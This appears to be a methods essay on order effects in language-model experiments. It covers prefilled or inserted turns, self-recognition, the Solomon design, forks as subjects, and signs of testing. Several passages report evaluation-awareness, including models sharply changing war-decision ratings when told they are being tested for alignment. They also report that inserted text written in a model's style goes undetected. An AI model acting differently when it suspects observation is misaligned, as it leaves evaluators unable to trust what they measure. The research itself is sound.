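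These results concern sentences in the middle of a chain of reasoning, and earlier chat turns may work differently. A chat turn is complete and a user message follows it, so the model doesn't have to continue reasoning that someone else started. To test whether the result extends to chat turns, a researcher could take 50 endorsements that the model wrote and fork from each one twice, once with the original answer and once with a version that a different model had reworded without changing its meaning or length. If the feedback were candid about equally often in both branches, answers the model didn't write would probably be safe to use for that model and question.

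### Do models notice turns they did not write?

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when someone else has written part of their side of a conversation (a prefill). They asked eight models low-stakes questions, such as whether they preferred a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn, and kept only those that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. In the test closest to an order experiment, they inserted a complete earlier assistant turn that argued for the option the model did not prefer. The user then asked for one final answer. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

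Claude Opus 4.5 reported an insertion in about 9% of the altered conversations and in none of the unaltered ones. But it returned to its usual preference in about a third of the altered conversations, and in 28% it did so without reporting an insertion. For example, after an inserted turn in favor of a lawn, it switched to the wildflower garden and explained that "my first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued".

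Returning to a preference is weak evidence that a model noticed the insertion. A model that strongly prefers wildflowers might return to them even if it had written the contrary answer itself. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers had removed the questions on which the model's answers varied. In a further test that included questions it answered less consistently, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer more often when its preference was more consistent, but it was no more likely to report the insertion.

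Style had more influence on whether models reported an insertion. When another model reworded the inserted text, the odds that a Claude model would report it rose by a factor of 5 to 23, but the rewording had no consistent effect on how often the models reverted. Models reported fewer insertions when the text imitated their own style. Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 five of its own answers to follow when writing the inserted text, and the share of insertions it later reported fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for the opening of a reply, and from 9% to 0% for complete turns.

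The 9% is probably a low estimate of what Opus 4.5 can detect, because the researchers asked for an immediate answer. When they let the model reason first or explained how insertions work, its accuracy on complete turns rose from near 50%, which is chance, to about 70%. In another experiment, 14 models continued conversations in which the researchers had replaced one turn, and every model mentioned tampering unprompted in less than 1% of its replies, so reading transcripts for complaints is a poor way to check whether a model noticed an edit.

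Testing software can also reveal that a message was inserted. In one set of transcripts, the software had added tags to some assistant messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it had not written those messages. Leaving the tags in changed its rate of attribution on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. The standard display did not show the tags, so researchers need to inspect the exact text they send to the model.

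G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition without asking the model. They measured entropy, which is low when a model gives one next token nearly all the probability and high when it spreads the probability over many. Five chat models read replies to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy on the replies it had written. Across the study, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion.

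Even a model's own words can raise its entropy if the researcher moves them to follow a different request. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe haggis and saved the opening of its reply, "Haggis is". They then asked it to think of any food and made its reply begin with those words. Entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same opening followed the request about haggis, and the same happened with all seven other topics. The second request is also more open-ended, which could itself raise entropy, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the version of the model without chat training showed the reverse pattern.

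Llama could also report these openings when asked, through a mechanism that seems separate from the one that affects entropy. But an experimenter can't infer from higher entropy whether feedback will become more or less candid. Some of the tests used only Llama, and the prompts were much simpler than most real conversations. G. and Lindsey note that their models were well behind the most capable ones. Wang and colleagues could test only models whose services allow prefilling and whose preferences were stable. They did not examine what happens inside the models, and neither study measured an order effect.

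### How noticing could bias an order effect

Suppose the researcher inserts an endorsement into every elicitation-first branch, and the model treats 30% of them as someone else's words. If it ignores those, its feedback will be candid 60% of the time, as in the isolated branches, instead of 80%:

```
ignores the insertion:      0.7 x 80% + 0.3 x 60% = 74%
takes it as sign of a test: 0.7 x 80% + 0.3 x 95% = 84.5%
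```

An endorsement raises candor by 20 points when the model writes it, but the inserted version would appear to raise candor by 14. If signs of tampering instead made the model suspect a test and give candid feedback 95% of the time, the effect would appear to be 24.5 points, so the researcher can't assume the bias makes the effect look smaller.

The bias can also differ between the answers being compared. An inserted endorsement is close to what this model usually says, while "No, not especially" is not. Suppose the model accepts the endorsement but rejects 30% of the inserted denials, and compensates by giving candid feedback in 90% of those cases. Feedback after a denial would then be candid 69% of the time instead of 60%, and the difference between the two answers would shrink from 20 points to 11. Models seem most likely to reject rare answers, which are also the ones experimenters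 are most tempted to insert.

This may be a bigger problem for questions about values than for low-stakes questions. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with questions about ethics and AI safety. When they inserted reasoning for the answer Opus 4.5 did not favor, the model reverted to its favored answer 87% of the time, compared with 49% for the low-stakes questions. It almost never attributed the inserted text to someone else, and often described it as its own mistake.

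A researcher who wants to know whether the model recognizes an insertion should ask on a separate branch after the feedback, because asking or warning the model beforehand changes the experiment. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 that its turns might contain inserted text, it reverted 17 to 45 points more often and also became more likely to abandon answers that nobody had altered.

### Choosing how to change a turn

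There are four main ways to change an earlier turn:

| Method | What stays fixed | What it disturbs | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanking: replace the answer with a placeholder | The question and everything before it | Removes all of the answer and adds text the model would rarely write | Testing whether a visible answer matters at all |
| Rewriting: edit the answer or write a new one | The features the researcher keeps, such as length or position | Style, and how likely the model was to write the text | Testing one feature, such as a promise to point out flaws |
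| Transplanting: move an answer from another context | The exact words of a real answer | How well the answer fits what came before it | Testing whether an earlier influence acts through the answer |
| Resampling: draw new answers and select among them | Everything before the answer | Nothing before the answer, but selected answers can differ in several ways | Estimating the effect of answers the model gives |

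Whichever method the researcher uses, the model should regenerate all of its later turns, because the original ones may refer to something that is no longer there. Blanking can also remove information the model needs. When Li and colleagues blanked all the models' earlier replies, scores rose on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell on programming tasks.

Macar and colleagues used transplanting to study hints. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For 40 questions, they took a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They moved progressively longer pieces of it into a prompt with no hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each. The more of the chain they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, so the reasoning could lead to that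 answer even without the hint.

However, they had selected chains that ended in the hinted answer, and such chains would probably lead to that answer whatever had prompted them. A researcher could avoid this problem in the candor experiment by generating answers under a system prompt that asks for blunt advice, then transplanting a random sample of them into the ordinary S. If the model's feedback were more candid after these answers than after its usual ones, some of the prompt's influence could be acting through the answer.

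Resampling is the best default for estimating an order effect, but it can require a lot of text. Suppose the researcher wants 50 answers of a particular kind and 20 pieces of feedback after each. If an answer averages 50 tokens and a piece of feedback 700, the feedback alone takes 700,000 tokens. The search for suitable answers adds the following:

| How often the answer occurs | Answers to sample | Tokens for the search |
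|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 25,000 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 2,500,000 |

The search takes more tokens than the feedback once the answer is rarer than about 1 in 280. In behavior-first branches, this happens at much less rare outcomes because every rejected sample is a full piece of feedback. Finding 50 examples of a kind that occurs 1% of the time would take 3.5 million tokens.

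For rare answers, the researcher can keep fewer of them and draw more feedback after each, though the result will then depend more on how those few are worded. The researcher can also write answers in the model's style, using its real answers as examples, and report the result as the effect of an inserted turn. It helps to first check whether the experiment needs the rare answer at all. An answer that occurs once in 1,000 runs can change the overall carryover by at most 0.1 percentage points, so someone who only wants to know how asking about candor affects the feedback can leave it at its natural frequency.

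## Where does the comparison with human within-subject experiments fail?

The comparison fails mainly because a researcher can reset and copy a model but not a person, and because the copies are not separate subjects. Researchers also have different reasons for measuring twice in the two kinds of experiment. Psychologists measure people twice so that each person serves as their own comparison and differences between groups can't distort the result.

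In a within-subject experiment, people remember their first answer, get better with practice, get tired, and try to work out what the study is about. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley describe participants who treat every part of the procedure as a clue for "divining the experimenter's intent". Forking from S avoids the effects of memory, practice and fatigue, but the model can still respond to clues in the prompt.

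### The Solomon four-group design

Isolated branches have a precedent in a design that the psychologist Richard Solomon published in 1949. Solomon's concern was that a test given before a treatment (a pretest) might change how people respond to the treatment. The design randomly assigns people to four groups, two of which skip the pretest:

```
pretest -- treatment -- posttest
pretest --------------- posttest
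           treatment -- posttest
                        posttest
```

The second and fourth groups correspond to branches in the running example, with the value question as the pretest and the feedback as the posttest. The difference between them is the carryover onto behavior, 78 minus 60. The other two groups show whether the pretest also changes the effect of a treatment. Suppose the treatment is a sentence in the user's message, "Please be direct":

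| | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Effect of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value question first | 78% candid | 88% candid | +10 points |
| No value question | 60% candid | 85% candid | +25 points |

A researcher who asked the value question in every branch would conclude that the sentence adds 10 points, but it adds 25 points for users who never ask about values.

Solomon found this kind of dampening in a spelling experiment, where a pretest made the training less effective. Campbell and Stanley had more reason to expect a pretest to strengthen the effect. In their example, an audience takes a 100-item test of anti-Semitism just before watching *Gentleman's Agreement*, a film against prejudice. The test might alert some viewers to the message when they would otherwise have enjoyed the love story without noticing it. Yet the few published studies they could find showed either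 no interaction between pretest and treatment or a dampening one.

Psychologists often lack the resources to run four groups. Campbell and Stanley think the gains "may not be worth the more than double effort", and usually prefer to run only the two groups without a pretest. With a model, the extra groups require only more runs. Forking also avoids a problem in Solomon's own study, which sent a randomly chosen half of each class to another room with unfamiliar teachers. The pupils must have wondered why. With forking, nothing in one branch reveals to the model that the others exist.

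Solomon's design has only one order, so it can't show how giving feedback changes a later statement about candor. That requires the behavior-first branches.

### How much do questions change what people do?

Psychologists call a question's influence on later behavior the question-behavior effect. In *The question-behaviour effect*, Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016) trace it to a 1980 study in which Sherman asked only some people to predict whether they would do something. Of those asked, 31% later reported doing socially desirable acts, compared with 4% of the others. For undesirable acts, the figures were 40% and 68%.

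Later research found much smaller effects. Wilding and colleagues combined 94 tests and estimated an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations, with smaller effects in the more carefully controlled studies. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomized trials with about 104,000 participants and estimated an average of 0.06 standard deviations. If 60% of feedback were candid at baseline, an effect of 0.06 would raise that to about 63%, and an effect of 0.14 would raise it to about 66%.

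Even 0.06 may be too high. The six trials that had published their plans in advance averaged -0.02, with an interval from -0.07 to 0.04, while the other 37 averaged 0.09. But the trials that Miles and colleagues rated at low risk of bias still showed an effect of 0.07. The six preregistered trials' results also varied, and two-thirds of their participants came from a single study of cancer screening, so they don't rule out an effect on other behaviors.

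These figures are a poor guide to carryover in models. In the sycophancy task described earlier, a questionnaire about independent judgment lowered the rate at which models gave way from 55% to 0%. The models still had the whole questionnaire in their context, whereas the people in the health trials mostly acted weeks or months after answering, with no questionnaire in front of them.

### Washout and resets

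A washout period works only if the effect of the first measurement fades, and with people it may fade slowly, so a psychologist can't be sure how long to wait. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites a study in which students who were asked about their intentions to exercise reported exercise rates 12 percentage points higher two months later. In another study, questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18% a year later.

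Waiting between conditions can reduce order effects in people, but not in a language model. If a researcher asks a model about candor and sends it a business plan a month later in the same conversation, the question is still in the context. But adding text may weaken the question's influence. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, explains that recent turns can overshadow earlier ones, so a model may eventually contradict its own answers.

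A researcher could measure this by putting 0, 10 or 50 turns of unrelated conversation between the value question and the plan. Each length would need its own control branch, with the same unrelated turns but no value question, because those turns could also change the feedback. A weakened influence can also return if the user writes "Remember what you told me about candor", because the model can then draw on an answer from 50 turns earlier.

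Restarting from S removes the carryover at once, but deleting the value question from a longer conversation may leave some of it. Suppose the model answers the question, criticizes one plan and then receives a second plan. If the researcher deletes the question and the answer, the criticism of the first plan stays in the context, and it may be harsher because the model answered the question first.

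### A thousand forks are not a thousand subjects

A thousand forks of one model share the same weights, whereas 1,000 human participants have each had a different upbringing. In Lin's example, a researcher analyzes 1,000 completions as though they came from 1,000 participants and gets confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

Lin also describes a study in which language model agents failed to reproduce the "wisdom of crowds". The average of many people's guesses can be accurate because their errors partly cancel. The agents' errors weren't independent, so averaging couldn't remove them.

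The forks are still separate draws from one model's distribution of replies, so the interval of 9 to 27 points for the carryover in the running example is valid for this model, starting from this S. The interval is too narrow for a claim about language models in general.

Schools have the same problem. When researchers assign whole classes to different teaching methods, Campbell and Stanley advise treating each class's average as one observation, because chance has operated on classes and not on individual pupils. Didenko and colleagues cite a formula from survey research that shows how much grouping matters:

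```
effective runs = total runs / (1 + rho x (runs per model - 1))
```

Rho is the share of the variation between runs that comes from differences between models. Suppose rho is 0.2 and the researcher wants the average rate of candid feedback across models. A thousand runs of one model then give about as much information as single runs of five randomly chosen models. Fifty runs from each of 20 randomly chosen models, also 1,000 in total, give about as much as single runs of 93.

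Ignoring how prompts are grouped can cause an even larger error. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), treating every reply as independent would have overstated the sample size for one measurement more than a hundredfold.

### When are two contexts the same subject?

A within-subject comparison requires the same subject in both conditions. Whether two fresh contexts meet this requirement depends on where the disposition comes from:

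| Source of the tendency toward candor | Contexts that share it | Evidence for this source |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | All contexts of that model | Candor stays about as common when the instructions and conversation change |
| The instructions | Contexts with the same system prompt | Candor becomes more or less common when the system prompt changes |
| The conversation before S | All branches from S | Candor changes when the researcher removes that conversation |
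| The first measurement | Only the branch that contains it | Candor differs between elicitation-first and isolated branches |

In the first three cases, a fresh-context pair from S compares two results from a subject with the same disposition. In the last case, answering the value question creates the disposition, so a separate copy of S doesn't have it. Only a same-context pair includes it, and that pair always includes carryover too. Several sources can also contribute at once.

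Philosophers disagree about what the subject is. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the main candidates, which include the model itself and the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. David Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues even if a different model takes over the conversation. Jonathan Birch rejects all of these, arguing that little connects one step of a conversation with the next except the transcript and the similarity of the weights.

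Beckmann and Butlin defend the view that the subject is the virtual instance. They reply to Birch that, besides the transcript, a model passes internal information from each token to later ones, and that this is much more information than the transcript contains. When Llama 3 70B predicts the 102nd token, it draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions. They also take seriously the idea that the subject is a persona, which could appear in many conversations with one model. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) cites work that distinguishes six ways to think of an AI's self, including the weights, the instance and the character.

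An experimenter doesn't have to settle this debate, but should say which level a claim is about. The level also affects what to record, because some services switch between a standard model and a reasoning model during a conversation. If one answers the value question and the other gives the feedback, the conversation is one thread but involves two virtual instances. A gap between the statement and the behavior could then be a difference between the two models.

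Forking gives one subject two continuations, which never happens in human experiments. The internal information that Beckmann and Butlin describe is computed from the text and the weights, so it is the same in both branches at the fork, apart from small rounding differences. After that, both branches are equally continuations of the original conversation. The question of which one is the original subject has no useful answer, and the experiment only requires that they began the same.

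### What would one particular run have done?

Forks show how often a model gives candid feedback with and without the value question, but not what a particular run would have done in the other condition. Psychologists can't observe this for a particular person either, and can only estimate averages across people.

Sharing random numbers between two branches gives each run a partner in the other condition, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher chooses how to pair the runs. Suppose, as in the earlier example with "weak" and "promising", that feedback is candid if the shared number is below 0.60 in the isolated branch and below 0.78 after the value question.

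The software could just as well put the candid outcomes at the top of the range in the second branch, so that feedback is candid if the number is above 0.22. The rate would still be 78%, but the pairs would look very different:

| Pairing rule | Candid only after the value question | Candid only without it | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, candid outcomes at the bottom in both branches | 18% of pairs | 0% | 18 points |
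| Separate random numbers | 31% | 13% | 18 points |
| Same number, candid outcomes at the top in one branch | 40% | 22% | 18 points |

Suppose a user received flattering feedback in an isolated run and wants to know whether asking about candor first would have prevented it. Feedback is not candid in 40% of isolated runs. Under the first rule, asking first would have made the feedback candid in 45% of those runs (18 of the 40 percentage points). The figure is 78% with separate numbers and 100% under the last rule. All three answers are consistent with the candor rates of 60% and 78%.

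The researcher could find out which number the software used in the flattering run and reuse it after the value question, but that would show only what this particular software does with that number. Software that assigned numbers to words differently could give another reply from the same model probabilities. The defensible answer for the user is that asking the value question first raises the chance of candid feedback by 18 percentage points.

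### A human correlation has no exact counterpart

Kocielnik and colleagues compare their results with a correlation of about 0.47 between what people intend to do and what they do. When the questionnaire and the task were in one conversation, the models' correlation averaged 0.40 over the three tasks other than implicit bias. The researchers describe this as human-level coherence, but the two correlations measure different things.

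One difference is memory. A person who fills in a questionnaire about exercise and goes to the gym the following week may remember the answers, but doesn't have them in view and has done many other things since. The model has the exact wording of every question and answer in a same-context pair, and none of it in a fresh-context pair. The human case falls between these, closer to one or the other depending on the delay and how much the person remembers.

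The correlations also compare different things. The human correlation is positive when people with stronger intentions act on them more than people with weaker ones. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated theirs within each model, across different settings and two versions of the questionnaire. A closer counterpart would test whether, across many models, those that state stronger intentions also act on them more. It would also put a long stretch of unrelated text between the questionnaire and the task.

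There is no single human benchmark. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* combined 109 results on exercise, from 47,548 people, and found an average correlation of 0.41, but 95% of the variation between those results came from something other than chance. A model with a correlation of 0.40 might be above the human figure for one behavior and below it for another.

### Signs of testing survive a reset

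Restarting from S removes the value question, but the business plan itself can look like a test. It may contain obvious planted flaws or end with a request for a score from 1 to 10. Campbell and Stanley note that even people who take only a posttest may wonder about its purpose.

Chupilkin's experiment on war shows how strongly a sign of being tested can affect a model whose context contains no earlier measurement. The prompt cast the model as a country's leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. It included analysts' forecasts of whether the probability of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost would each be low or high. The model then rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100.

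The five forecasts combine to give 32 scenarios. Each of the 20 models rated every scenario 10 times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and 10 times without it, for 12,800 ratings. The sentence lowered average willingness from 20.72 to 7.29, a drop of 13.43 points (95% interval 10.65 to 16.20). The drop ranged from 5.41 points in Gemini 3.5 Flash to 26.77 in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose average fell to 0.06.

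The sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect in 17 models and civilian deaths in the other three. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect in 12, mostly because success and domestic support mattered less. After adjusting for the narrower range of scores, Chupilkin found no clear evidence that the models on average gave more weight to civilian deaths.

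Signs of testing might make a model's feedback depend more on the flaws in a user's plan and less on how excited the user sounds. An experiment on candor could miss this change if it reported only how often feedback was candid. To detect it, the researcher would have to vary both the plan's flaws and the user's excitement.

Chupilkin's analysis treats each model as one unit and bases its interval on how much the models differ, so the 12,800 ratings don't make the result look more certain than it is. But the models were not a random sample. The sentence was also unusually direct, and subtler signs of testing may have smaller effects. The experiment can't separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values", and Chupilkin doesn't interpret the drop as deception.

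Psychologists deal with this problem by making the test part of ordinary life. Campbell and Stanley praise a 1958 study by Page in which 74 teachers wrote brief comments on randomly chosen papers when they returned a regular exam. The comments improved performance on the next regular exam. As far as anyone could tell, none of the 2,139 students knew about the experiment. The equivalent for a model is to use plans and messages like those real users send, and to score the replies afterwards instead of asking the model for a rating in the prompt.

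### Where the comparison still holds

Wording affects both people and models. A review that Wilding and colleagues cite found larger effects when researchers asked people to predict their behavior (0.29 standard deviations) than when they asked about intentions (0.12). Asking a model "Will you point out the flaws in a user's plan?" might likewise affect its feedback more than asking "Do you intend to point out the flaws in a user's plan?" A researcher could test this by running a set of branches for each wording. Models can also be sensitive to changes that most people would ignore. In one study that Lin describes, relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences.

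Both people and models can also respond to what a question suggests about the person asking it. People guess at the experimenter's purpose, and a model may infer facts that the prompt leaves out. In an example from Lin, a model simulating shoppers seemed to assume that when a product's price rose from $5 to $8, competitors' prices and past prices had changed too, and its simulated shoppers at first became more likely to buy as the price went up.

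In the running example, the value question may suggest that this user prefers blunt advice. The researcher could give the model the same description of the user in every branch, so that the question reveals less about the user. But Lin warns that spelling out background facts can make them unusually prominent. Saying that the user has no preference between blunt and gentle advice might change the feedback, so the researcher should also run the isolated branches with and without that sentence.
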